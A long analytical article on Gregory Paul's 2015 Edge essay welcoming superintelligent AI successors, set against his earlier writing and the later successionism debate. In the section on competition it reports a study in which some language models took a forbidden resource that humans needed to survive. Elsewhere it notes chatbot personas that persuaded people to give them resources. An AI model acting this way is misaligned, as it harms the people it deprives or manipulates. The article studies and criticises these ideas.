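# Gregory Paul's 2015 Edge essay on what artificial intelligences will think of humans

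## The essay and Paul's earlier writing on machine minds

Gregory Paul's *What Will AI's Think About Old-Fashioned Human Minds?* (2015) is an essay of about 650 words on what will happen to humans once machines think better than they do. Paul, an American dinosaur researcher and illustrator, wrote it for the website Edge.org. He expects machines to become conscious, surpass people and take over the planet, and he mostly approves. He also thinks nobody could prevent this, and people who want to keep up should move their minds into computers. He had been arguing versions of this since 1996, when he published a book on the subject with Earl Cox, a specialist in applied artificial intelligence.

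Paul works outside the universities. From 1977 to 1984 he was an informal research associate and illustrator for the palaeontologist Robert Bakker at Johns Hopkins University. He has no degree in palaeontology, but he has written or co-written more than 30 scientific papers. The dinosaurs most people imagine are "Greg Paul dinosaurs", according to Scientific American's *Greg Paul's Dinosaurs*. He also writes about religion. Edge's biography page, *Gregory Paul*, links to "Why the Gods Are Not Winning", a 2007 essay he wrote with Phil Zuckerman. In the same year he published a journal article on the number of children who die before they are old enough to form a view of God, which he took as evidence against a benevolent creator. He returns to both evolution and these children's deaths in the essay on machines.

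Paul wrote his essay for the Edge Annual Question. Each January John Brockman, a literary agent who publishes and edits Edge, puts one question to a group of scientists and writers and posts their short answers together. The 2015 question was "What do you think about machines that think?" Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) lists 186 responses totaling 131,500 words, an average of about 700, so Paul's brevity was normal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, another contributor, mentions in a blog post, *Edge Essay* (2015), that contributors had not seen the other responses before they submitted their own, so Paul was not replying to any of them.

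Brockman began his prompt with warnings of the time about AI, including Stephen Hawking's remark that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He then asked what the AIs themselves might be thinking about, whether they would want civil rights or have feelings, and what kind of government they would choose for us. He also asked whether they and we would "include each other within our respective circles of empathy", that is, among the beings whose welfare each side cares about. Paul's title belongs with these later questions.

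### The argument of the 2015 essay

Paul opens with three assumptions. The first is that conscious minds obey the laws of physics and can run on something other than "the neurological meat found between our ears". This ability to run on other material is usually called substrate independence. The second is that conscious devices can therefore be built and will become more self-aware and more intelligent than humans. Paul uses "supermind" for a conscious artificial mind that is more intelligent than any human. The third is that human minds will then be obsolete, meaning that they can no longer compete with such machines at anything that matters.

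Paul says openly that he is presuming all this, and he doesn't argue for any of it, which is understandable in a 650-word essay. But the word "therefore" makes the passage look more like a proof than it is. If minds can run on other materials, a conscious machine is possible in principle, but it does not follow that anyone will build one, or that it would surpass its makers. A reader could also accept that minds obey physics and still suspect that consciousness depends on the chemistry of living brains.

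He next calls the development of superminds "a good idea". *Homo sapiens* has its positives, he writes, but it is a severely limited system, badly "designed" by evolution, and it is doing grave damage to its planet. He adds that the planet gravely harms people too. By his figures, disease has killed about half of the roughly 100 billion children born so far. Preserving humans indefinitely as they are now would be a "static conservation project", at odds with an evolutionary process in which species come and go. He sees no reason to presume that humans deserve exceptional protection, particularly if their successors are capable of conscious thought. He is accepting that machine minds would replace humans as the dominant thinking beings on Earth. The condition about conscious thought matters because machines that outcompeted people without being conscious would make them just as obsolete, but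 Paul would have much less reason to welcome the change.

Then, "to be blunt", he tells readers that their views hardly count, because humanity is not in charge. He points out that nobody could build a working aeroplane in 1901, the year his grandmother was born, but a hobbyist can now build one in a garage. Shortly before his own birth, nobody understood the structure of DNA, and now schoolchildren do experiments with it. He says information technology will "probably" go the same way, until making a thinking machine is no longer very hard. He also says that plenty of people will want to create such minds or become them, and that governments that legislate against it will fail.

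Paul's inevitability claim is that if superminds are technically possible, somebody will build them, whatever people say or governments forbid. He concedes that the technology may never work, in which case superminds will be neither a problem nor a benefit. This is slightly at odds with his opening, which presumes that conscious machines can be built, but it makes the claim more modest than its tone suggests. He is just as dismissive of the debate over the Singularity, the expected moment when machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human intelligence, likening it to the "pretty useless discussions" people held in the 1800s about powered flight.

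Paul reaches the question in his title only in the last of his five paragraphs. He says humans need not fear slavery, because they are "too inept and inefficient" for smart robots to bother exploiting, and points out that corporations already try to get by with as little human labour as they can. He does not discuss whether the machines would feel anything towards people or include them in a circle of empathy. He also does not discuss alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend, or explain how his superminds would come to have their aims.

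Paul says people can escape being "uselessly obsolete" by uploading, which means moving or copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer. He describes this as a passage from "growth-limited biobrains" into "rapidly improving cyberbrains", but gives no further detail. He ends by saying that if high-level intelligence can get out of the billions of human bodies now weighing on the ecosystem, the biosphere could return to its "prehuman vitality". He doesn't say what would happen to people who would rather stay in their bodies, although the recovery he hopes for depends on most of those bodies disappearing.

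### *Beyond Humanity* (1996)

Nineteen years before the essay, Paul and Cox made the argument at length in *Beyond Humanity: CyberEvolution and Future Minds* (1996), a 487-page book. In its catalogue entry, the publisher, Charles River Media, asks what will happen to us after we teach our computers and robots to think. Cox ran a company called the Metus Systems Group and advised large firms on AI. Paul seems to have contributed the evolutionary frame, judging by a description of the book on the Secular Policy Institute's website. According to that description, Darwin saw that evolutionary change drives the world but failed to appreciate how far, or how soon, the evolution of technology would change human minds.

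The publisher's press release of 12 November 1996 said that "cyber-intelligence" would probably replace human intelligence "within the lifespan of many who are alive today". The release survives because a reader, Enigl (1996), forwarded it to an e-mail list the same day in *Reverse Engineering of God*. It also quotes from the first chapter, where Paul and Cox say that combined progress in computing, neuroscience and nanotechnology will bring the most significant evolutionary developments since the origin of life. In the same passage they "maintain" that mind and conscious thought are entirely natural and physical, so the processes behind them are knowable and people can replicate them "for the purposes of personal immortality". The 2015 essay opens with a version of this claim as a presumption, whereas Paul and Cox asserted it in their own names and attached a purpose that Paul later dropped.

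The political critic Charles Rubin quoted more of the book in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, his 2003 New Atlantis attack on writers he called "extinctionists". One passage gives the motive: "First we suffer, then we die. This is the great human dilemma." In another, Paul and Cox expect humans' niche on Earth to be "crowded out by a better and more competitive organism". They deny that this would be the end of humanity, saying it would end only humanity's existence as a biological life form.

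Rubin discusses Paul and Cox alongside the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had already described a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" in *Mind Children* (1988). Many of the ideas in Paul's 2015 Edge essay thus came from a small school of writers and were more than 25 years old by then.

### The 2009 essay

Paul first wrote about the subject for Edge in 2009, in response to Brockman's question "What will change everything?" His answer, *The First Major Upgrade of the Human Brain*, starts with his own chances of living to see it. By current norms he could expect another third of a century, perhaps more if he took after the grandmother in the aeroplane comparison, who turned 100 in 2001. Medicine might extend that further. He mentions a powder made from pig bladders that can regrow a severed fingertip, military-funded researchers who hope to replace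 worn-out body parts at will, and drugs that would help the body repair its cells better. He writes that technology will sooner or later make "death optional".

He then waves most of this away as a sideshow. The human brain has had no major upgrade since the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, and it breaks a basic rule of information processing, which is to back up the data. So the brain has to go too, and Paul sets out how:

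1. Surgeons use computer implants to replace damaged parts of the brain, such as the hippocampus, a structure that is needed for forming memories.
2. Once the implants work for patients, healthy people choose them as upgrades.
3. The devices keep improving until they outperform the tissue around them, and it makes less and less sense to go on thinking with "the old biological clunker".
4. Minds that were once human become entirely artificial and move into dispersed robot systems.

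The sequence is persuasive because nobody ever has to make one drastic decision. The first step is ordinary medicine, and each later step looks like a slightly better version of the one before.

Paul bases his timing on computer hardware. With computing power doubling every year or two, he expected cheap personal computers to match the raw processing power of a human brain in "a couple of decades", so around 2029. If the hardware arrives, he argues, conscious thought by technological means "should be possible". That is a large leap, because a machine may perform as many operations per second as a brain without running anything like a mind, and Paul does not explain who will work out what the machine should compute.

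The rest of the essay is close to what Paul would write six years later. He argues that people in their present form could not compete with "immortal superminds" and would have little left to do, and that most would choose to become robotic. He thinks stopping the process is "probably not possible" and that a ban would work about as well as the war on drugs. Paul, a dinosaur specialist, ranks the replacement of humanity with the great turning points of evolution, including the extinction that killed the non-avian dinosaurs. He predicts that supernatural religion will disappear once ordinary minds are as powerful as gods, which he calls "a pleasant secondary effect". He admits to having hardly a clue what the new society would be like.

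### What changed between 1996 and 2015

| | Paul and Cox, 1996 | Paul, 2009 | Paul, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Within the lifetimes of many people then alive | Cheap computers level with the brain by about 2029 | No date |
| Reason to leave biology | Suffering and death | Death, the lack of a backup, obsolescence | Obsolescence |
| Route | Brains "down loaded into receptacles" | Medical implants, then elective ones, then a wholly artificial mind | Uploading, with no steps given |
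| Religion | A selling point of the book | Evaporates | Absent |
| Environment | Unclear | Absent | Humans damage the planet, which could recover without their bodies |

The deepest change is in the motive for leaving the body. In Paul's 1996 and 2009 writing, people do so because they don't want to die, a reason that would hold even if no superminds existed. The 2015 essay drops personal immortality from the argument and keeps only the need to keep up with machines, which the machines themselves create. Someone content to die an ordinary death could ignore the earlier offer, but the later one sounds more like a warning.

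The order of events also changed. In the 2009 essay, many of the superminds are former people who were transformed one implant at a time, so the question of what "they" will think of "us" hardly comes up. In the 2015 essay, the machines first arise as separate beings and humanity's successors, and humans then seek to join them. Brockman's prompt may explain some of this change, since he described AIs as a group with wants and a society of their own. The older book has elements of both accounts, since a better organism crowds out humanity but humanity survives in another form.

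Paul also became more certain that nobody could stop the rise of machine minds, and his reasoning changed, as his two uses of the grandmother example show. In 2009 he recalls that as a girl she never imagined crossing oceans in near-sonic aircraft, to show that people underestimate exponential progress. In 2015 he uses the year of her birth to mark a time when flight was too hard for anyone, and argues that technology gets easier until it is cheap enough to build in a garage and no government can police it. The second version supports the claim of inevitability much better, and it doesn't need a forecast. Paul gives no year in 2015, and says only that the necessary technologies are "not on hand" and will come "eventually". He therefore can't be wrong about the date, but readers have less to test. The period covered by his looser 1996 forecast hasn't ended, since many people who were alive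 then are still alive.

In 1996, publicists used religion to sell Paul's book, promising an "often irreverent" look at the future of religion and suggesting that bookshops shelve the book under that heading, among others. The 2015 essay never uses the word. The only trace of Paul's writing on God is his mention of the dead children. In the 2007 article he used their deaths to argue against a benevolent creator, and here he uses them to argue against the natural condition of the human species.

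It is unclear when Paul began making the environmental argument. The press release that Enigl forwarded places the book "in the tradition of Future Shock and Silent Spring", the latter being Rachel Carson's 1962 book on the harm done by pesticides. Nothing else in the release concerns nature, however, and a publicist might have cited Carson simply because people heeded her warning. The passages in The New Atlantis are about suffering, death and competition. Paul and Cox may still have made the argument somewhere in their 487 pages. The 2009 Edge essay does not mention the damaged planet, while the 2015 essay uses it to help open the case for superminds and ends with a hope about it.

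The essay was printed later in 2015 as "What Will AIs Think About Us?" in *What to Think About Machines That Think*, the collection of answers edited by Brockman (2015). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, pointed out in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* that many of the essays were retitled for the book. Paul's new title is tidier but loses "old-fashioned", which hinted at newer kinds of human mind to come. The essay appears to be his last published piece on the subject. His books since then have been field guides to dinosaurs, pterosaurs and marine reptiles.

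## Whether replacing humans is acceptable and whether it can be stopped

Paul argues for accepting superminds because replacing humans would be no great loss and because nobody can prevent it. These reasons are independent, since someone could dread replacement and still expect it, or welcome it and think governments could stop it.

### Whether humans deserve protection

As numbered premises, Paul's argument about value is:

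1. Evolution "designed" humans badly, and their abilities are severely limited.
2. Humans do grave damage to the planet, and the planet does grave damage to them. Disease alone has killed about half of all children ever born.
3. Species come and go continually, so preserving humans much as they are goes against the way evolution works.
4. There is no reason to assume from the outset that humans deserve exceptional protection, particularly if their successors are conscious.
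5. So developing superminds is a good idea, even though they would replace humans.

The first two premises are complaints about humans, but the conclusion compares humans with superminds. Paul presumes that superminds would be more intelligent, but they could be more intelligent without treating the planet, or one another, any better than humans do.

The figure for child deaths is the only number in the argument. It goes back to *Theodicy's Problem*, Paul's 2007 article against a benevolent creator. There he puts the number of people ever born at some 100 billion and the number who died before maturity at 50 billion or more. The only good records from before modern medicine come from places such as Europe in the 1700s and India in the late 1800s, where half or more of all children died. Paul assumes that earlier societies did no better. He then gives rough figures for the causes:

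| Cause | Paul's estimate of child deaths |
|---|---|
| Disease, including birth defects | Tens of billions, perhaps 20 billion of them from malaria |
| Hunger | A few billion |
| Injury | About one billion |
| Killing by adults | Tens of millions |

Other research supports the totals well. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, estimated in 2022 that about 117 billion people had ever been born. In 2013, Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson collected death rates from dozens of historical and hunter-gatherer populations and found that nearly half of children died before adulthood.

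Paul's essay wrongly attributes all of these deaths to disease. If hunger killed three billion children and injury one billion, disease killed at most 46 billion of the 50 billion, or 46% of everyone born. By these figures the exaggeration is small, but the true share is probably lower, because Paul's breakdown has no separate entry for premature birth or difficult deliveries, which are among the main causes of death in young children today. The categories also overlap, because hunger weakens children who then die of an infection. In a later article, *How the Megadisasters of the Innocents Disprove...*, he attributes some 50 billion child deaths to "nonhuman causes", which is safer wording.

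Humans have already solved much of this problem, which is the bigger difficulty for Paul's argument. In *Theodicy's Problem*, Paul says that around 1900 a fifth of American children died before the age of five, and that adults then used science and technology to make such deaths rare in rich countries. Worldwide, fewer than one child in twenty now dies that young. Paul wanted to show that prayer had failed where medicine succeeded, but this history also weakens his later essay, because a harm that people are steadily reducing is a poor reason to replace them.

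### From species turnover to what people should do

Species do come and go, but that doesn't settle what a species should do when it sees the danger coming. Charles Rubin, the critic of the "extinctionists", answered this argument in a 2003 article in The New Atlantis, whose targets included Paul and Cox's book. He accepted that humanity cannot last for ever, but found in evolutionary theory no "obligation to commit suicide". In his view, people may go on adapting their surroundings to suit themselves for as long as they can. He added that if machines really are the fitter competitors, they should at least have to prove it, and that there is more to humanity than intelligence.

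Rubin returned to the subject in *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, a review in The New Atlantis of Adam Kirsch's 2023 book about people who look forward to human extinction. He points out that every individual dies, yet nobody thinks this alone justifies suicide or homicide. He also argues that being able to build something does not create a duty to build it.

These points refute the view that evolution requires humans to step aside, but it is less clear that Paul holds that view. He says only that there is "no a-priori reason" to consider humans special, and he may just be demanding that their defenders give a reason. They can give one without claiming that humans are special. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) describes what Torres calls the consensus view, that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused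 suffering or cut lives short against people's will. This reason concerns the people alive at the time and doesn't depend on the standing of their species. Paul overlooks it because he argues about the value of species and doesn't consider individuals.

A second answer is that people may reasonably care more about whoever carries on what they value. Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, turns this into a formula. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, designed it mainly to work out what an AI should care about when others can copy or alter it, but he applies it to humans too. An agent *u* values an outcome by adding up the wellbeing of every being *i*, weighted by that being's connection to the agent:

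$$S_u = \sum_i c_u(i) \cdot w(i)$$

Here *w* is wellbeing and *c* is a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the agent's identity, such as its memories, relationships and traits, the other being carries. If *c* is 1 for everyone, the result is utilitarianism, and the agent should accept replacement by anything that produces slightly more wellbeing. Suppose a human future would contain 100 units of wellbeing and a machine future 150. An agent who weights everyone equally would prefer the machine future, but one who gives future humans a weight of 0.4 and machines 0.1 would value the human future at 40 and the machine future at 15.

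Paul's argument works best with equal weights, and he gives no reason to adopt them. The weights can also help his argument, though, because superminds that began as uploaded people might still value much of what those people valued, which would make replacement seem far less of a loss. A supermind that did not begin this way could use the same formula to justify favouring its own kind.

### If the successors are not conscious

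Paul says humans have the least claim to protection if their successors are capable of "self-aware conscious thought". The word "particularly" before that condition suggests that he might accept replacement even without it. How much this matters depends on why extinction is bad, and Torres separates two main answers:

- **Equivalence views:** extinction is bad only because of how people die out. Violent replacement would be terrible even if the machines were conscious and happy, but there would be nothing wrong if everyone freely chose not to have children.
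- **Further-loss views:** extinction is also bad because of everything that would then never exist, such as future happiness, art and science.

Torres mostly holds an equivalence view, on which the successors' inner life hardly matters, though it can matter enormously on a further-loss view. Torres notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", while Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Under such definitions, machines could kill every living person without causing "human extinction". Paul and Cox similarly denied in 1996 that the end of biological humans would be the end of humanity.

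If superminds are not conscious, that defence fails under Greaves and MacAskill's definition, unless something other than consciousness can give a machine moral status. There might be factories, spacecraft and brilliant mathematics, but nobody to enjoy them. Paul avoids this possibility by presuming from the start that the machines are conscious, but people facing the real decision could not presume that. Rubin noted in 2003 that humans infer consciousness in others from outward signs, and a machine trained on human writing may produce those signs even if it feels nothing.

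In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) points out that some ChatGPT personas had already persuaded people to give them resources, become emotionally dependent on them and campaign for AI rights. This is evidence that the personas can persuade people, but it is little evidence of whether they are conscious. If humans were replaced in the mistaken belief that AIs are conscious, no humans would be left to correct the mistake.

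### The debate over AI succession in 2025 and 2026

Paul, a dinosaur specialist, held an unusual view about computers in 2015. By 2025 that view was called successionism and had supporters much closer to the technology. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that year that succession to AI, or to humans enhanced by it, is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no government or consensus runs the world, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

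Sutton is more cautious than Paul about what comes next. He says the result could be good or bad, and that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". Patel accepted all four steps but still wanted to influence the outcome. He said a Russian unhappy with the tsar in the 1900s would have been wise to ask what kind of change was on offer. He suggested giving AI sound values, as parents try to do with children, without planning its whole life. Sutton replied by asking whether any values are universal.

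Sutton's talk abstract *The future of AI* went further, arguing that if AI is the inevitable next step in the development of the universe, people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". This is Paul's species-turnover argument on a larger scale, and it has the same gap, because many inevitable things, such as earthquakes, call for preparation but give no reason for pride.

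Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, puts more weight on value. On the page for his podcast episode *AI Is a "Deep Fake of Intelligence"*, he says his series aims to work out how to define and create a "worthy successor". In September 2025 he held a symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences, with guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He suggested that people should let AI carry the flame if it can take it further and have experiences better than any human could imagine. His argument requires the successor to be conscious, a stricter condition than Paul's "particularly if". A researcher from a large AI company set a looser condition when he told Vox's reporter that human extinction would be acceptable because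 AI had learned from human text, so the human spirit would live on.

The reporter, Sigal Samuel, replies that value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us". But she agrees with the successionists that humans have never been a fixed category and won't look the same in a million years. She thinks opponents need to explain which changes to welcome, not just tell people to stay human. This partly supports Paul, whose phrase "static conservation project" fairly describes the weakest form of the opposing view.

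Torres is more alarmed, and argues in Jacobin (2025) that many Silicon Valley leaders see the replacement of humans by digital beings as progress. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* similarly says that a preference for human extinction is "hiding in plain sight" within transhumanism, longtermism and accelerationism. "Extinction" here includes people turning themselves into the new beings, which many transhumanists hope to do, as does Paul. That is very different from wanting everyone dead, but it does little to reassure people who don't want to join them.

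Kulveit asks why such ideas spread. He argues that people who build AI while fearing what it may do are under strain, and that a story in which replacement is noble or inevitable relieves it. Paul's essay has at least three of the usual ingredients Kulveit lists: a low opinion of humanity, partly from environmental guilt; a high opinion of the successor; and a belief that replacement is inevitable. This doesn't make Paul wrong, and Kulveit says he is mostly setting aside whether the ideas are true.

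His more useful criticism is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, but then rely on the bolder claim that the kinds likely to happen if nobody intervenes are good. Paul is open to this criticism because he gives some reason to think that a conscious successor could be acceptable, and then says that whatever successor arrives will do so regardless of what people do.

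### The inevitability claim

Paul's second argument can also be set out in steps:

1. Technologies that nobody can manage at first become easy, as building aeroplanes and experimenting with DNA did.
2. Information technology will probably go the same way, until thinking machines are not very hard to make.
3. Many people will want to make them or become them, whatever others think.
4. Laws against this will fail.
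5. So if superminds are possible, they will arrive and take over.

Paul then argues that if the technology never works, there is nothing to discuss, and if it does work, the machines will take over "whether we like it or not". Either way, he concludes, what people say now "does not count for much".

Paul's two analogies are reasonable evidence that techniques get cheaper, but both are successes he picked in hindsight. They also involve cheap versions of old achievements. A hobbyist can build a light aircraft but not an airliner, and a child can extract DNA from a strawberry but not design an organism. So the analogies make it likely that amateurs will one day have today's AI, but they don't show that amateurs will keep up with the leading developers. Amateurs wouldn't need to keep up if one cheap supermind were enough.

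The history of both technologies also supports Paul less than he thinks. The Wright brothers read nineteenth-century writers on flight before they built anything, so not all of those discussions were useless. Biologists voluntarily paused some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974, met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on precautions, and then resumed. They changed how people used the technology, although they did not stop it.

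The dilemma omits the possibility that discussion does nothing to stop superminds from arriving but still affects what happens when they do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superminds have a 90% chance of arriving whether or not anyone prepares. If they arrive, the chance of a good result is 30% without preparation and 50% with it. The chance that they arrive and the result is good is then 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% without preparation and 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% with it.

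| | Nobody prepares | People prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Superminds arrive, good result | 27% | 45% |
| Superminds arrive, bad result | 63% | 45% |
| Superminds never arrive | 10% | 10% |

Preparation doesn't change the last row, but even if superminds were certain to arrive, it would raise the chance of a good result from 30% to 50%. To defend the dilemma, Paul would have to argue that nothing humans do beforehand can affect how superminds behave, perhaps because minds so superior would discard whatever aims their makers gave them. He doesn't argue this, and he ends the essay by advising people to upload themselves, which would be odd advice if human choices made no difference.

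Ancient philosophers knew a similar puzzle as the idle argument. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, the doctor cannot help, so there is no point in calling one. Cicero reports the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus's reply that you may be fated to recover *by* calling the doctor. Chrysippus believed in fate but still thought that actions mattered, because outcomes come about through them. Paul's version is weaker than the ancient one, since he claims only that the machines are bound to arrive and leaves open how humans will fare.

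Nobody stopped aviation, but from the 1920s governments licensed pilots, certified aircraft and investigated crashes, and flying became far safer. Even the aeroplane in Paul's garage generally needs an airworthiness certificate before it can legally fly in the United States. Outright prohibition worked less well. In 1899 governments at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons or similar new inventions for five years, and within two decades aircraft were bombing cities.

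### Whether anyone can limit AI

Human cloning is the best counterexample to the idea that people always build what they can. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, but nobody has credibly shown that a cloned person exists. Many countries ban human cloning, and widespread disgust probably also discourages it. In his review of Kirsch, Rubin defends the ethicist Leon Kass, who argued in 1997 that people should treat their repugnance at cloning as a reason to think harder. But cloning a person is dangerous and earns little money, whereas AI is useful to almost everybody. Rubin listed commercial, military, medical and intellectual incentives to develop it. He thought human extinction was avoidable, but doubted that trying to limit the power of computers was a promising approach.

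In 2009 Paul compared a ban on such technology to the war on drugs. That comparison fits the leading AI systems of 2026 badly. People can make drugs in a kitchen, but for now only a few companies can train the most capable models, because training them takes huge data centres and specialised chips. Governments know who these companies are and could inspect or restrict them.

But the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only some months behind the leading companies' models. Once a developer has released one, no government can recall every copy. If the gap stays that small, limiting only the leading companies would cause a delay of only months, and a longer delay would require controlling the open developers too, many of them in China. This is the best current evidence for Paul's claim, and it supports his point about falling difficulty better than either of his own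 analogies.

Some of the people building these systems do not consider limits futile. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal still needs agreement, and it faces the objection in the first step of Sutton's argument, that no common authority can hold everyone to it. Even a successful limit wouldn't refute Paul, since he sets no deadline. A delay of twenty years would be consistent with his essay and would give people more time to prepare.

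## What superior machines would make of humans

Paul calls what machines will think of human minds "the important question", but he answers it in one sentence. He says machines won't enslave people because people are too inept and inefficient to be worth exploiting, which doesn't explain what machines will think of them. In 2009 he had said slightly more. He expected machines of "subtle sophistication and sensitivity", not "crude Terminators" or robots like Data, the Star Trek android who longs to be human, and he thought these machines would expose people as big-brained apes. Their sensitivity might make them kind to people, but it wouldn't guarantee it, since humans are fairly sensitive too and every other species of great ape is endangered.

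### Why machines might not want slaves

The prediction about slavery rests on economics. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an hour of a person's work is worth $2 to a machine, and keeping that person alive costs $5 for each hour worked. A machine that owned the person would lose $3 an hour, before paying for guards. If it hired the person instead, it would offer at most $2 an hour, which is too little to live on. Slavery and employment are both workable only if a person's work is worth at least as much as their upkeep.

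Paul is right about slavery if people are that inept. But the same premise makes people useless as employees and removes a reason to keep them alive. Something similar happened to American horses and mules, whose numbers fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960 because tractors and lorries did their work more cheaply. Farmers didn't dislike the horses, but they stopped breeding them. People have more protection than horses because they own property and write laws, and they could live on rents or on taxes paid by machine businesses. That protection lasts only while the machines respect human property and law, and Paul expects them to "take over the planet".

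An economist might object that people could still find work because of comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit even very unequal partners. A machine that is better at everything still has limited capacity, so it may gain by leaving its least valuable tasks to people. But the principle doesn't guarantee that this work will pay enough to live on. The machine in the example gains by paying $1.50 an hour, a wage too low for the worker to afford food.

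As evidence, Paul points out that corporations already try to use as little human labour as they can. This does show that employers dismiss workers they don't need rather than enslave them. But workers who lose their jobs survive because families, governments or other employers support them, and Paul doesn't say who would support humans in a world run by machines.

For now, people are useful to machines because they can do physical tasks. Pérez Colomé's El País article *Hire a human* (2026) describes a website called RentAHuman, where AI agents offer people money for tasks the agents can't perform. One recruit stood in the centre of Budapest with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job". Pérez Colomé calls the site's success "symbolic for now". RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles and suggests jobs such as inspecting a shopfront or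 collecting a package. A profile shows only that somebody signed up, so the number of completed jobs could be far smaller. People or companies presumably own the agents and supply the money, so the site is partly a new way for humans to hire one another.

Still, the machines are the inept ones in these jobs. Any danger of exploitation may therefore come early, while machines need human bodies to act in the world, and fade as robots improve. Paul's prediction is about the later period.

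### Indifference, competition, hostility and care

Slavery is only one way for the strong to treat the weak, and human ineptitude has little bearing on most of the others.

| Attitude | What machines would do | Does human ineptitude make it less likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Keep people for their work | Yes |
| Indifference | Ignore people, and perhaps harm them by accident | No |
| Competition for resources | Take land, energy or materials that people need | No |
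| Hostility | Harm people deliberately, out of malice or as a threat | Only if inept people also seem harmless |
| Care | Look after people for their own sake | No, since care doesn't depend on usefulness |

Competition is the easiest to add to the economic example. If a machine could earn $4 an hour by using the land and energy that support one person for computing, leaving that person alone would cost it that much, even if the person asked it for nothing. The machine would therefore have a reason to want the land even if it felt no hostility toward anyone.

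Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, tested 11 language models in a simulation of this kind of conflict. Several AI agents needed resources to survive and could cooperate, draw on a permitted supply, or take from a forbidden supply that humans critically needed. Some models behaved ethically, some exploited the humans' supply, and others changed with the circumstances. Many behaved worse when resources were scarce. When Mohammadi and Yavari added a feedback system that imitated guilt and satisfaction, the agents broke the rules less often. A language model loses nothing when its character dies in a text simulation, so this is weak evidence about how models would act if their survival were really at stake. But it shows that scarcity can lead some models to act against human interests without any hostile instruction.

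The roboticist Hans Moravec was more hopeful and expected our "mind children" to treat us like parents. Charles Rubin replied in The New Atlantis that "prey" was a more likely label for a defeated evolutionary competitor. He argued that people restrain the law of the jungle with morals that suit their biological nature, and that beings with a different nature may not find those morals compelling. We can't count on their love, curiosity or compassion either, because those are human traits. Rubin compared us to a lemur trying to imagine a good human life, and thought the lemur's task was easier because it shares more with us than we would share with our machine descendants.

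Paul also considered the reply that machines might keep something human at their core, as people supposedly keep a "reptilian brain". He answered that biological evolution builds new parts on old ones, but machines that redesign themselves can choose what to keep.

Rubin argues persuasively that we can't foresee compassion in such beings, but by the same reasoning we can't foresee predation, and "prey" is as much a projection from biology as "parent". He also pays little attention to what developers might do beforehand. Today's developers train language models on human writing and then try to align them, so the first very capable machines may be less foreign than Rubin imagined. Researchers have begun to test whether this training produces anything like care for people.

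### How language models value people and their work

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked whether language models favour goods that other models describe. One of the co-authors is Jan Kulveit, who wrote about the spread of successionism. The team collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and summaries of 250 films. Five models wrote their own versions, and the same five then chose between the human and AI versions, seeing each pair in both orders. Human judges made similar choices without knowing who had written what. The results were:

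| Item | AI writer | AI judges who chose the AI version | Human judges who chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

AI descriptions might be better than human ones, so Laurito and colleagues inferred bias only where models preferred the AI version more often than human judges did. However, they had just 13 human judges, with six for each kind of item, so the human figures are rough. Some models also strongly favored whichever text came first. When GPT-4 compared film summaries, it chose the first one 73% of the time.

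Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid choices, confirmed the main finding, and tested whether each model especially preferred its own writing. The estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), so it may be zero. The models seem to favor the same style of prose, and a person who used a chatbot to write an advertisement would benefit as much as a machine would.

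That makes the result a good example of how indifference could hurt people, though a poor one of machines siding with their own kind. Laurito and colleagues worry that people will have to pay for AI writing help just to compete, and that autonomous agents could gradually push humans out of the economy. This could happen without anyone deciding to exclude them, and it is much closer to the obsolescence Paul describes than to slavery.

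Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied preferences about people more directly. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes and made them answer only "A" or "B". From many such choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number for how strongly the model prefers it. Because models don't always give the same answer, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is:

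$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The function Φ turns the gap into a probability. If two outcomes have averages one point apart and a spread of one point each, the model should choose the better one about 76% of the time.

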